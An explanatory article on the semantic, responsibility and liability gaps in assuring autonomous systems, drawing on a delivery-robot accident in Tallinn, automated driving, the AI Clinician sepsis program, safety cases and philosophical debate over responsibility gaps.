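# Semantic, responsibility and liability gaps in assuring the safety of autonomous systems

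## The three gaps and their common causes

In engineering, an autonomous system is a machine or program that makes decisions independently of human control. The term covers driverless cars and advisory programs, such as one that recommends drug doses but leaves a doctor to decide whether to give them. When such a system injures someone, it is hard to work out what it should have done (the semantic gap), who is to blame (the responsibility gap) and who must pay (the liability gap), because the usual ways of answering these questions assume that a person was in charge.

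An accident in Estonia raises all three problems. At about 6 p.m. on 26 October 2026, a delivery robot drove onto a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn against a red light. A bus driver braked sharply, standing passengers fell, and up to nine people were injured, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). Starship Technologies operated the robot for the delivery firm Bolt. Starship attributed the misreading of the signal to the night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the pedestrian and vehicle signals, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents. The city's transport company alleged that the robot had left before the police came. Starship replied that its telemetry showed the robot waiting safely beside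 the road for several minutes.

Presumably nobody at Starship wanted a robot to cross on red, and "do not cross on red" is an easy rule to write. It is much harder to specify every arrangement of lamps, posters and darkness in which the robot must still pick out the right light. It is also hard to say who deserves blame. The engineers did not steer the robot onto the crossing, and they may have had no way to foresee what that junction would look like to its sensors after dark. The bus driver was trying to avoid a collision.

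Another question is who pays the passengers. They could conceivably claim against Starship, Bolt, the transport company or their insurers, but any claim needs a legal basis. Such claims can also take a long time. *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (KYMA, 2026) describes a suit against Starship by a parking attendant who alleges that one of its robots knocked her down in the autumn of 2023. A victim may also not know which company to pursue. *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) mentions a New Jersey cyclist who plans to sue both Uber and an autonomous vehicle company over one alleged collision.

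### The paper and its scope

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) brought the three problems into a single analysis. It appeared in the February 2020 volume of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. Simon Burton worked at the engineering company Robert Bosch. Ibrahim Habli and John McDermid are computer scientists at the University of York, where Phillip Morgan taught law and Zoe Porter taught philosophy. Tom Lawton worked at the Bradford Royal Infirmary. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme, based at York, funded part of the work.

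The paper focuses on systems that use machine learning, which derive their behaviour from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. It mainly covers accidents and physical injury. Although it acknowledges other risks, it treats physical harm as the root of concerns about safety, moral responsibility and civil liability. It considers three kinds of human actor: the manufacturer (which includes designers, developers, programmers and engineers), the operator and the user. Its two running examples are a highly automated car, at the upper end of the scale of autonomy, and a program that advises on sepsis treatment, at the lower end.

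Some engineers dislike the word "autonomous". Fraunhofer IKS, the German research institute behind *Closing the gaps*, prefers to speak of levels of automation because "autonomy" can suggest a system that adapts its own goals, and the institute does not think such a system should do safety-related work in open and changing surroundings. Burton and colleagues use "autonomous" in a weaker sense, which includes systems that pursue a fixed goal but decide without human control how to pursue it.

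### What each gap is

The semantic gap is the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they explicitly specify. Intentions are partly implicit. A human courier does not need to be told that a glowing advertisement is not a traffic light, but an engineer must either put that knowledge into the specification or get the machine to learn it and then show that it has learned it properly.

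Burton and colleagues took the term "semantic gap" from car engineering. *How to Reach Complete Safety Requirement Refinement for Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2015 paper by Bergenhem, Johansson and colleagues, examines how automated driving would fit ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles. Engineers who follow the standard refine broad safety goals into detailed requirements, and at each phase they have to argue that the requirements are complete and correct. Bergenhem and colleagues argued that automated driving makes this harder because the car's electronics take on more complex tasks, whose definition stays partly implicit. They proposed adding more steps of refinement and amending the standard to include them. Burton and colleagues are less hopeful about completeness. They consider a full specification "very difficult, if not impossible" to formalise for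 the environments they have in mind, so engineers can at best narrow the gap and keep working on it.

The responsibility gap is the difference between being causally involved in a harm and having the control and knowledge needed to deserve moral blame for it. Burton and colleagues treat control and knowledge as necessary conditions and trace them to Aristotle. A person has the relevant control when the action reflects what they intended or wanted. The knowledge condition requires that they understood the action and its likely consequences. Many people contributed to the Tallinn accident in the minimal sense that it would not have happened without their work, but possibly none of them meets both conditions.

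This term comes from an older paper, Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts from the usual way of dividing responsibility between a machine's manufacturer and its operator. The operator is responsible for what the machine does as long as it works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. The operating manual marks the point where control passes from manufacturer to operator, because it tells the operator what to expect. Matthias argued that learning machines upset this arrangement because they keep changing their own rules while in use.

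In one of Matthias's examples, an imagined version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, learns that galloping saves battery power, gallops around the flat and injures a small child. Matthias asked whether the manufacturer, the parents who switched the robot on, or nobody could justly be held responsible. For a growing class of machine actions, he thought nobody could, because no one has enough control over them to take responsibility. Society would have to either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face the responsibility gap.

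Matthias mostly treated moral and legal responsibility together. Burton and colleagues separate them, which may be their most useful addition to his idea, because in practice either can exist without the other. An insurer can compensate an injured child when nobody deserves blame, and an engineer who does deserve blame may owe the family nothing in law. Matthias noticed that society sometimes uses taxes and insurance to spread the cost of an accident that was nobody's fault.

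The liability gap is the risk that a victim bears a loss because no one is legally liable to pay for harm an autonomous system caused. Burton and colleagues work with English tort law, the law of civil wrongs, and measure the gap against what the victim could have claimed if a human employee had done the same job and caused the same harm. So the gap can exist even when the victim has some claim, because that claim may be weaker than it would have been with a human employee.

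### Three shared causes

Burton and colleagues trace all three gaps to the same causes. One is the complexity and unpredictability of the environment the system operates in. A city street contains more variety at any moment than a designer can list, and it keeps changing. An advertiser can put up an illuminated poster the week after engineers finish testing a junction. Burton and colleagues call such an environment an "open context".

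Another cause is the complexity and unpredictability of the system itself. Its computational methods are intricate, and even experts often cannot explain how it reached a decision. It represents its surroundings only partially, which limits the situations it can handle. A system that learns in use, or is designed to predict what its users want, may also later behave differently than it did when its designers tested it.

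The remaining cause is the transfer of decisions from people to the system. Some of these decisions used to require human interpretation, ethical judgement or knowledge of the law, and nobody had to specify how to make them because a competent adult could manage. The transfer also changes the work left to people. Someone who used to drive now has to watch the machine, stay alert and understand what it is doing, and designers have to plan for that new job too.

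Burton and colleagues summarise their analysis in a table, which this version condenses:

| | Semantic gap | Responsibility gap | Liability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What is missing** | The normal conditions for a complete specification | The normal conditions for moral responsibility | The normal conditions for civil liability |
| **When it arises** | Design phase | All phases | All phases |
| **Whom it concerns** | Manufacturer | Manufacturer, operator and user | Manufacturer, operator and user |
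| **The risk** | The specification leaves acceptable safety unclear | No one is morally accountable for harm | The loss falls on the victim |

The table slightly simplifies the argument behind it. It places the semantic gap in the design phase, but Burton and colleagues also describe that gap as a continuing problem that forces engineers to amend specifications after a system enters service. The three causes also don't contribute equally to every gap. Burton and colleagues attribute part of the liability gap simply to replacing an employee with a machine. The complexity of the machine and its surroundings then worsens the victim's position.

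### How one gap feeds the others

The semantic gap helps explain the other two. Blaming a manufacturer for a system's behaviour requires that the manufacturer controlled the behaviour and knew what to expect. If the manufacturer cannot fully specify what the system should do, the behaviour may not reflect the manufacturer's intentions, which weakens the case that the manufacturer controlled it. The behaviour is also harder to foresee, which weakens the case that the manufacturer knew what to expect.

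A negligence claim against a manufacturer faces a similar problem. The claimant has to show that the manufacturer failed to take reasonable care and should have foreseen the risk by the time the product left its control. This is difficult to prove if the dangerous behaviour emerged later, from learning or from a change in the streets. In the Tallinn case, the outcome could depend largely on whether a careful company would have tested its robots beside illuminated advertisements at night.

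A better specification should therefore help with all three problems, since a manufacturer that has thought through a situation in advance has more control over the outcome and fewer excuses. It would not be enough, though. Burton and colleagues say their remedy for the responsibility gap deals only with harm that stems from the design, not with what people do to a system afterwards. And a machine cannot commit a civil wrong, however well its makers have specified it, so an employer that replaces staff with machines would still escape a kind of liability it used to carry.

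### The link to safety assurance

Safety assurance is the work of establishing justified confidence that a system is safe enough to use. For the kind of system Burton and colleagues consider, its main product is a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The argument divides an overall claim into narrower claims and supports these with evidence such as test results and analyses. ISO 26262 already requires a safety case for cars.

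A safety case for a delivery robot might include the claim that the robot enters a crossing only when the pedestrian signal permits it. Test runs at many junctions could support this claim. But it would also rest on an assumption about the surroundings, for instance that the robot's cameras can tell the pedestrian signal from other lights after dark. If the assumption fails at one junction, the argument no longer covers that junction.

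For this reason a safety case depends on the operational design domain, the conditions (such as roads, weather and speeds) in which the designers intend the system to work. Shrinking the domain is often the quickest fix. After the Tallinn accident, Starship rerouted its robots away from the junction while it investigated, in effect removing the junction from the domain.

A safety case has to justify the residual risk, the risk left after all measures to reduce it, because it cannot show that the danger is zero. Somebody has to decide how much residual risk is tolerable. Fraunhofer IKS regards governments and authorities as representing society's expectations about this when they draw up standards and regulations. Burton and colleagues say that with autonomous systems it is hard even to know how much confidence to demand.

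Their central thesis is that measures addressing the three gaps can inform the safety assurance of autonomous systems. For the responsibility gap they propose reflective equilibrium, in which designers and others revise particular judgements and general principles against each other until the two cohere. This process could also help settle what level of risk is acceptable. For the liability gap they propose a statute that would make the user of a system liable for it, much as an employer is liable for an employee, so that nobody has a legal incentive to choose a machine more dangerous than the person it replaces. They want the safety case to record which gaps its authors have found, what they have done about them, and where the designer's responsibility ends and the operator's or user's begins.

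"Can inform" is a modest claim, and Burton and colleagues call much of what they propose "largely aspirational". They open with a bolder claim, that autonomous systems disrupt established practice in design, ethics, law and safety assurance. Three of the six later joined a larger York team that took a more moderate view. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues hold that autonomy does not subvert existing safety processes, though engineers must supplement them, especially where machine learning handles perception and decisions.

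Philosophers and lawyers dispute the other two gaps more directly. In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Zoe Porter (2021) moved on from her earlier position and argued that there is no responsibility gap, because responsibility traces back to the people who delegated a task to the system, even if they did not foresee the harm. Those who think existing law largely copes can cite a European Union rule, described in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), that makes a vehicle manufacturer liable for damage from defects in its products, including automated vehicles, even if it was not at fault.

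## Specifying what a system should do and arguing that it is safe

Engineers normally write down what a system must do and then check that it does it. Burton and colleagues use a driverless car and a medical adviser to show how this can fail. Engineers struggle to write a specification for the car at all. The medical adviser has a precise specification, but it leaves out much of what a good doctor does, and testing the adviser properly could put patients at risk.

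### Automated driving

An automated car performs four tasks in sequence. It senses its surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), sometimes helped by digital maps or signals from roadside equipment. Its software then works out where the car is, what else is on the road and how everything is moving. Next it selects a driving strategy, and finally it carries it out with the brakes, engine and steering.

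How much of this the car must manage alone depends on its level of automation, on the scale set by the engineering association SAE. At Level 3 the car drives itself, typically on a motorway, but a person must be ready to take over if the system fails or reaches the edge of its operational design domain. A Level 4 car has its own fallback and doesn't rely on a person to take over. Burton and colleagues discuss Level 4 vehicles that drive in cities, which they consider much harder to make safe despite the lower speeds. The streets are crowded, and with no backup driver the specification has to cover even situations in which no completely safe option remains.

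Traffic law doesn't settle what the car should do, either. Human drivers sometimes cross a solid line to get round an obstacle, and a car that does not cross it may surprise the driver behind and cause a rear-end collision.

Nobody can write a rule that picks out a pedestrian from raw pixels, but a neural network can learn to do it from examples. However, its output can change sharply between frames that look the same to a human. Burton and colleagues illustrate this with made-up but realistic figures. A network gives an object in one video frame an 83% probability of being a pedestrian. In the next frame, it gives the same object a 26% probability of being a pedestrian and 67% of being a road sign. If the car brakes when the probability of a pedestrian is above 50%, it brakes for the first frame and not for the second. Averaging over several frames would reduce these swings, but it would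 also delay braking, and it wouldn't help if the network stayed wrong for a full second.

Engineers who use a neural network don't have to write the rule for recognising a pedestrian, but they do have to show that the network has learned the right one. They can't do this by inspecting the network, because its workings are hard to decipher, or by testing every combination of clothing, posture and light. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, point out that the training data serves as part of the specification, since the network learns from it what the world looks like. Anything missing from the data is therefore also missing from the specification.

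A car can also perceive a scene correctly and still make a bad decision. McDermid and colleagues therefore recommend one safety analysis for errors in the system's picture of the world and another for decisions that would be wrong even if that picture were right. The flickering pedestrian example belongs in the first analysis and the solid line example in the second.

### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a severe infection with organ failure. Doctors treat the resulting low blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but disagree about the right balance. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented a program that recommends doses of both. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions lead to the highest total reward.

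The developers trained the program on the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients in Boston, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. They cut each record into four-hour blocks. For each block, the program uses 48 variables to assign the patient to one of 750 states, which are groups of patients with similar readings. It can recommend one of five dose levels for fluids (zero or one of four ranges) and one of five for vasopressors, which makes 25 combinations.

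The records show how often patients in each state moved to each other state after a given combination of doses. In simplified form, the program calculates the value of giving dose *a* in state *s* as

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × *V*(*s*′)

where *P* is the probability of moving to state *s*′. The value *V* is +100 if the patient survives for 90 days and −100 if the patient dies. For any state in between, it is the value of the best dose available there. A dose that leads to survival 80% of the time therefore scores 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60. The program recommends the dose with the highest score, and on the whole it recommends more vasopressor and less fluid than the patients really received.

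The probability *P* depends only on the patient's present state. Two patients with the same readings get the same recommendation, even if one has been recovering all day and the other getting worse. Doctors also use the patient's history and a physical examination. Burton and colleagues note that the electronic record misses some fluid losses, and that the program might recommend more fluid for a patient who a doctor can see already has too much. They also thought the four-hour step would make the program more responsive than a doctor and bedside nurse. This seems doubtful, since the program's developers had called the step "quite coarse".

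### Judging the advice from past records

The AI Clinician's developers tested it with off-policy evaluation, which uses the records of patients whom doctors treated in their own way to estimate how well a different treatment policy would have worked. A more direct test would follow the system's advice for some patients, give others standard care, and compare the results, but the advice might be dangerous, and doctors may refuse to follow a recommendation they consider unwise.

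Their method, weighted importance sampling, gives most weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the program would have recommended. If patient *i* had outcome *G*ᵢ, the estimated value of the policy is

Σ *w*ᵢ*G*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

The weight *w*ᵢ is a product of ratios, one for each of the patient's time steps. Each ratio is the probability that the program would give the recorded dose divided by the probability that doctors would. Suppose a program always recommends the same dose, and doctors choose that dose half the time. A patient who received it at all of 14 steps, about the average record length, has a weight of 2¹⁴, or 16,384. A patient who received any other dose even once has a weight of zero, so a few patients can determine the result.

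Those patients may also differ from the rest in ways that the 48 variables don't capture. A doctor may give little fluid because the patient looks well, and if the patient survives because they were well, the low dose will look more effective in the estimate than it was. *Medical world models* (2026), a review, warns that doctors' habits, hospital practice and the selection of patients for treatment confound past clinical data, and calls for validation on new patients.

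Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, used this kind of evaluation and found that a policy of giving no drugs scored better than the doctors in most of their runs. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied, in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, that scoring a zero-drug policy this way excludes every patient who received a drug, leaving only the healthiest. They said the AI Clinician couldn't be benefiting in the same way, because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. They also objected that Jeter and colleagues had built a different model and used only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments.

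The objections about replication are fair. But the explanation of the zero-drug result also shows that a policy can score well because of which patients the method counts, and the reply doesn't measure how much of this bias remains in the AI Clinician's score. The developers tried to keep the program close to normal practice. In 513 of the 750 states, it recommends something that doctors did more than 5% of the time. In the other 237, the records contain few examples of the recommended treatment. Komorowski and colleagues themselves described the system as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

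Later audits have questioned whether the AI Clinician's estimated gains reflect any real benefit from treatment, according to *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of similar methods in stroke care. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) evaluated a newer program with the same number of dose combinations, again on past records, because the program could not be tested on live patients.

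### Looking for dangerous advice

It is easier to check whether advice is plainly dangerous than whether it saves lives. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, took this approach. The team included developers of the AI Clinician and Ibrahim Habli, one of the authors of *Mind the Gaps*. They defined four hazards:

- giving little or no treatment to a patient with very low blood pressure
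- giving the maximum vasopressor dose to a patient with high blood pressure
- giving no fluids to a patient with low blood pressure who probably needs them
- giving the maximum fluid dose to a patient who probably has too much fluid already

Doctors made one of these hazardous decisions at 21,489 of 984,269 data points, or about 2.2%. The original AI Clinician would have done so at 20,079. It did better than the doctors on three hazards and did not differ significantly from them on withholding fluids. The team then retrained the program with a 30-point penalty for each hazardous decision, which reduced the count to 18,929, or 12% below the doctors' figure.

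The comparison probably makes the program look better than it is, because some of the doctors' "unsafe" decisions will have been deliberate, for instance when they left low blood pressure untreated in a dying patient. The estimated overall values are even harder to interpret. They were 99.5 for the original program, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the doctors. If the scale still ran from −100 to +100, 99.5 would mean that almost all patients survived and 0 would mean that half died, but about 22% of the patients in the original study died.

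Still, the penalties did change the program's behaviour in the intended direction. In effect, the team added to the specification four things that doctors take for granted. But the retrained program recommended hazardous treatment almost 19,000 times, and Festor and colleagues list other hazards they had not covered, such as giving large amounts of fluid to patients with heart failure.

### The remedies and what they cost

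Burton and colleagues' main remedies for the semantic gap all make the task smaller, for example by restricting the domain. A Level 3 car may drive only on certain stretches of motorway, in decent weather and without overtaking, while a Level 4 car may stay within a mapped part of a city. The drawback is that the car can't take its passengers anywhere else. The AI Clinician handles only intensive-care patients, and this limit is hard to relax. *Beyond Prediction* (2025) describes an attempt to assess it for emergency departments, where fewer than 1% of patients had complete data by the sixth hour.

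Another remedy is to limit what the learned components do. Engineers can add a different type of sensor, check the network's output for plausibility, or have traffic lights transmit their status by radio. A transmitted signal might have helped the delivery robot in Tallinn, which misread a red light. These measures add parts and expense. In the AI Clinician, the simple model of states and doses makes the program easier to explain but misrepresents how doctors decide.

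The last remedy is to keep a human in charge. This limits the car to situations in which a driver can supervise, or in which it can pull over and stop. It may not make the car safer, either. McDermid and colleagues think that cars which share control with a driver, around Levels 2 and 3, may pose higher risks than Level 4 or 5 cars, because people are bad at supervising automation and taking over suddenly. Burton and colleagues see a dilemma in medicine too, where a program that recommends treatments adds little if the doctor works out the treatment independently, but is effectively making the decision if the doctor accepts its answer blindly.

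Two experiments suggest that doctors do something in between. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 doctors through six cases each in a simulated ward, with a mannequin as the patient. The doctors said they would stop 83% of unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting requests for a senior colleague's help. They would also have stopped 29% of the safe ones. The researchers had invented the recommendations and made the unsafe ones extreme, so subtler errors might get through more often.

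In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) used advice from a real model, though not the AI Clinician. The model's recommendations scored better overall than the doctors' decisions on the records of 6,928 patients, but not in some kinds of complex case. The researchers then gave 228 American doctors up to six difficult written cases each, for which five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment.

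Doctors without advice chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time. Those who saw a single recommendation did so 56.3% of the time, but the difference was not statistically significant. If they had always followed the recommendation, the figure would have been only 31.8%. They copied the program more than they should have, and roughly as much when its advice was poor as when it was good. But many of those who got poor advice chose a dose close to the recommended one, which was often better. A human in charge therefore seems to catch a good share of the errors, though this experiment gives little reason to think that doctors do better with the program than without it.

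### A safety case that changes

Because each remedy limits what the system can do, Burton and colleagues want manufacturers to relax the restrictions gradually as evidence comes in. They propose that engineers, ethicists and lawyers work together at three points. When defining the operational domain, the group would decide what risk is tolerable there and which laws and local attitudes apply. During design, it would agree on acceptable behaviour in critical scenarios and use simulation to vary the details. If the system couldn't behave acceptably, the engineers would have to redesign it or shrink the domain. After an accident, the group would analyse what happened.

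Burton and colleagues expect the first version of a safety case, including its account of the gaps, to be wrong in places. They want manufacturers to compare it with data from the system in use, partly using machine learning, and correct it. They report some early validation of this idea in treating irregular heartbeat after chest surgery. They think updating will work best for the semantic gap. This makes sense because operating data can reveal an unexpected manoeuvre but not who deserves blame for it.

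### Fuller specification or bounded uncertainty

Engineers disagree about how a safety case should handle any remaining gap. Bergenhem and colleagues wanted to add refinement steps until the requirements were complete. Burton has moved further from this view. Rueß and Burton argue that current certification assumes a complete and correct specification before a system enters service, a condition that AI systems in open surroundings can't meet. They propose reducing uncertainty to an acceptable level, much as safety engineers already reduce risk as far as is reasonable.

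Their example is automatic emergency braking. Let *S* be the set of states in which the car is known to be safe, and *EB*(*S*) the states it can reach from there when the emergency braking acts. Engineers then need to prove that

*EB*(*S*) ⊆ *S*

or in words, that braking never takes the car out of the safe set. This is a much smaller job than specifying every street. However, the proof only helps if the car really is in *S*, and the car relies on its sensors to know that. If the network has mistaken a pedestrian for a road sign, the proof is valid and the pedestrian is still in danger. The argument therefore needs a bound on perception errors as well.

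Engineers can estimate such a bound for known errors by measuring how often they occur. Estimating it is much harder for situations that nobody has thought of, which Rueß and Burton call "ontological" uncertainty. This is the best argument for more specification, because engineers can measure a situation once they have written it down. But the work on the AI Clinician's hazards suggests that they can never list every situation, so it is more realistic to specify as much as possible and state openly what remains unspecified.

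McDermid and colleagues offer the most developed method for doing this. They consider a general list of hazards unrealistic for a complex setting, so in SACE, their process for whole systems, engineers identify hazards scenario by scenario. SACE also requires an argument about what happens when the system leaves its intended domain. A companion process, AMLAS, covers the learned components, from the choice of training data to tests on the final hardware. Independent engineers have used AMLAS on a pedestrian emergency braking system, and Festor and colleagues used parts of it on the AI Clinician. York has since combined both processes with its work on ethics in what it calls the BIG Argument, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI*.

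The weak point is deciding how much evidence is enough. McDermid and colleagues admit that their approach is not precise about this. Burton's paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium is also cautious. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) want AI systems to reach integrity comparable to that of conventional safety-critical systems, but they say only that a combination of new methods "may go some way" towards closing the gaps in assurance.

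### Standards and rules for vehicles

Since Burton and colleagues wrote, vehicle standards have expanded to cover part of the problem. ISO 26262 deals with hazards from malfunctions, but a camera and network can misread a scene without malfunctioning. In 2019 the document on the "safety of the intended functionality", which was meant to cover such cases, was still preliminary and concentrated on driver assistance. It became a full standard, ISO 21448, in 2022, and manufacturers following it must show that a vehicle's normal behaviour is safe. UL 4600, an American standard, covers the evaluation of autonomous products more generally. McDermid and colleagues observe that such standards mostly set goals and describe methods only in broad terms.

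The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration plans to identify "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles, with tests to measure them, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, wanted manufacturers to be able to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle complies. As of July 2026, the agency had not yet sought public comment, and it aimed to finish before the end of President Trump's term.

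This is closer to the fuller-specification approach, and recent failures show its appeal and its limits. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, recalled thousands of cars after some drove through construction zones at speed, and its cars repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. A regulator can write a test for each of these failures now that they have happened. But a car could pass every test and still mishandle a situation they don't cover, so a manufacturer would also need a safety case.

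The agency is also removing rules written for human drivers. In June 2026 it proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in driverless vehicles, which would help Tesla introduce its Cybercab. Nobody inside a car without a pedal or steering wheel can take over, so the manufacturer's safety argument could not rely on an occupant doing so.

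## Whether anyone deserves blame for the harm

When a driverless car without a brake pedal hits someone, nobody can fairly blame the passenger for failing to brake. It may also be unfair to blame the people who built the car, since they weren't there and may have had no idea it would behave this way. Burton and colleagues think nobody deserves blame in some such cases.

### The argument for a gap

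On the view that blame requires both control and knowledge, a person who lacks either one is not to blame. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually has both, because people make the decisions and engineers mostly understand how the machine works.

Both conditions are harder to meet when a car is driverless. The occupant may have no way to take over. The manufacturer works from an incomplete specification, so it has less control and foresight than usual, and it often can't explain the car's decisions afterwards. In borderline cases, where a human driver would use their own moral judgement, the manufacturer may not even know what the car ought to have done. All these people helped to cause the accident, but that alone doesn't make them blameworthy.

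The AI Clinician leaves a narrower gap, because a doctor decides whether to follow its advice. Its developers still can't be sure that advice that was sound when they designed the program will remain so, because best practice in sepsis has been moving from fluids towards vasopressors.

Burton and colleagues add, in a single sentence, that negligent ignorance is no excuse. If engineers don't know that their car misses pedestrians in the dark because they never tested it in the dark, they can't plead ignorance. This greatly narrows the responsibility gap, leaving only harm that a careful developer would not have foreseen.

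How much of the gap remains depends on when ignorance counts as negligent, and philosophers disagree about that. Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, describes two views. Michael Zimmerman holds that ignorance is culpable only if it results from an earlier act that the person knew was wrong. George Sher holds that people can be to blame without ever realising they were acting wrongly, as long as their ignorance comes from their own beliefs, desires and dispositions. An engineer who never thought about night driving might be blameless on Zimmerman's view but blameworthy on Sher's, so the gap is much larger if Zimmerman is right.

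### The trolley problem

Philosophers often approach driverless cars through the trolley problem, in which the driver of a runaway trolley can let it kill five people or steer it onto another track, where it would kill one. Burton and colleagues consider this a poor guide to design. Engineers wouldn't write such a choice into a specification. They try to keep the car out of dilemmas by making it drive cautiously and anticipate trouble. If it can't avoid a collision, it can at least reduce the force of the impact. A German government commission on automated driving also wanted designers to avoid dilemmas, and wanted the public to know what the cars can't do.

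The thought experiment is also open to a philosophical objection, because it assumes all else is equal. On a real street, small differences matter, such as whether the road is wet or a pedestrian has noticed the car, and nobody can list all the combinations in advance.

This seems right about trolley problems, but choices between harms remain. Burton and colleagues propose using simulation to find scenarios in which harm is likely whatever the car does. These scenarios are trolley problems with realistic details and probabilities restored.

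### Reflective equilibrium and the solid line

That method is reflective equilibrium, taken mainly from the political philosopher John Rawls. People weigh their judgements, principles and factual beliefs, such as what is technically feasible, against each other and revise whichever seem least secure. For an autonomous car, this would be done by a mixed team of "competent moral judges" who understand the technology, know city driving and have nothing to gain from the result. Lawyers could join them.

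Burton and colleagues only sketch how this would work, using a car that breaks the speed limit to avoid an obstacle. The steps are clearer in their other example, where a car must cross a solid line to get round an obstacle. Suppose a broken-down van blocks the lane. The team initially judges that the car should go round it, as most drivers would.

This judgement conflicts with the principle that the car should obey traffic law, and may also conflict with the principle that it should not endanger oncoming drivers for its passengers' convenience. But stopping the car risks a rear-end collision.

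The engineers then vary the scenario in simulation. With invented figures, suppose the car passes the van at 5 metres per second and spends 6 seconds on the wrong side of the road. If an oncoming car travels at speed *v*, the two cars together cover

*d* = 6 × (5 + *v*)

metres in that time, so the car needs a clear view at least that long. At 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) the distance is about 113 metres, at 60 km/h it is 130, and at 70 km/h it is about 147. If the sensors are reliable up to 140 metres, the manoeuvre is safe unless somebody is driving at about 70.

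The team now has to revise something. It could improve the sensors, keep the car off faster roads, or accept the risk from the occasional speeding driver. It might also change the principle from "obey traffic law" to "obey traffic law unless obeying it blocks the road and breaking it endangers nobody". If the lawyer objects that the law allows no such exception, the car has to wait.

If the law allows it, the specification might let the car cross a solid line to pass a stationary obstacle, but only at 5 metres per second or less, on streets where traffic rarely exceeds 60 km/h, and with a clear view of 140 metres. Otherwise the car would have to stop and call for help.

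According to Burton and colleagues, the manufacturer now has more control over such a case and understands it better, so it is a fairer target for blame. This is plausible. If the car later collides with someone driving at 70, the manufacturer can't say it never considered the risk, because it discussed and accepted that risk.

### Agreement is not control

However, agreeing on what a car should do doesn't give anyone control over what a learned system does. For example, a neural network that decides whether the road ahead is clear might overlook a grey car in the rain, so that the car fails to follow a sound specification. Burton and colleagues discuss elsewhere in their paper how hard it is to show that a network has learned the right thing. Reflective equilibrium helps with writing the specification, but only indirectly with showing that the system meets it.

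The method still helps indirectly. Once the team has settled on 140 metres, testers know what to measure, and engineers can add a conventional program that blocks the manoeuvre when the sensors detect poor visibility. A manufacturer that skips these tests can no longer claim it didn't know what to test. So the method probably does more to satisfy the knowledge condition than the control condition.

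A coherent set of views can still be wrong. A team can reach one that the street's residents would reject. It may also be hard to find people who have enough technical knowledge but gain nothing from a permissive specification, especially if the manufacturer pays them.

Burton and colleagues call the method a partial solution because it covers only harm that comes from the design. Somebody has to manage the discussions tightly enough to finish them before the technology changes. Ideally regulators would oversee the discussions, which would be a big change for most regulators.

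### Is there a gap at all?

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) asks those who worry about a responsibility gap to say exactly when it occurs. In his example, an engineer deploys an autonomous vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks, and it injures bystanders. She couldn't control or predict what it would do, but she is clearly to blame because she took no care. If a machine's autonomy doesn't excuse carelessness or malice, it can only excuse people who were careful. But careful people usually aren't to blame when an ordinary machine goes wrong either, so it isn't clear what difference autonomy makes.

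Burton and colleagues already accept part of this, since they don't excuse negligent ignorance. Their best reply would be that autonomy reduces how much a careful person can find out. Good testing reveals most of the dangerous behaviour of a conventional machine, but it leaves more undiscovered in a system that learns. On this view, the existing excuse that a careful person couldn't have known about the danger applies more often to autonomous systems.

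Königs also thinks that responsibility gaps, if they exist, are not very worrying. He rejects the fear that they would encourage harmful behaviour. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that a responsibility gap is a problem by definition, just as a calamity is. This argument settles little, because it may only mean that people should be slower to call something a gap. Champagne also argues that no one can foresee and limit what a truly autonomous robot does, but he means a robot with something like free will, which he says nobody has built yet.

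Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that responsibility gaps exist. They think every harm caused by an autonomous machine is either blameless or indirectly the fault of a designer, manufacturer, regulator or someone similar. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car, but is still to blame for getting into it. Similarly, engineers can be to blame for a crash because of what they neglected months earlier.

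In a later paper, *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) argue that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They define such a gap as a case in which blame is fitting but no human can be blamed. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and nobody can have a reason to do the impossible. So it must be possible to blame someone, which contradicts the definition.

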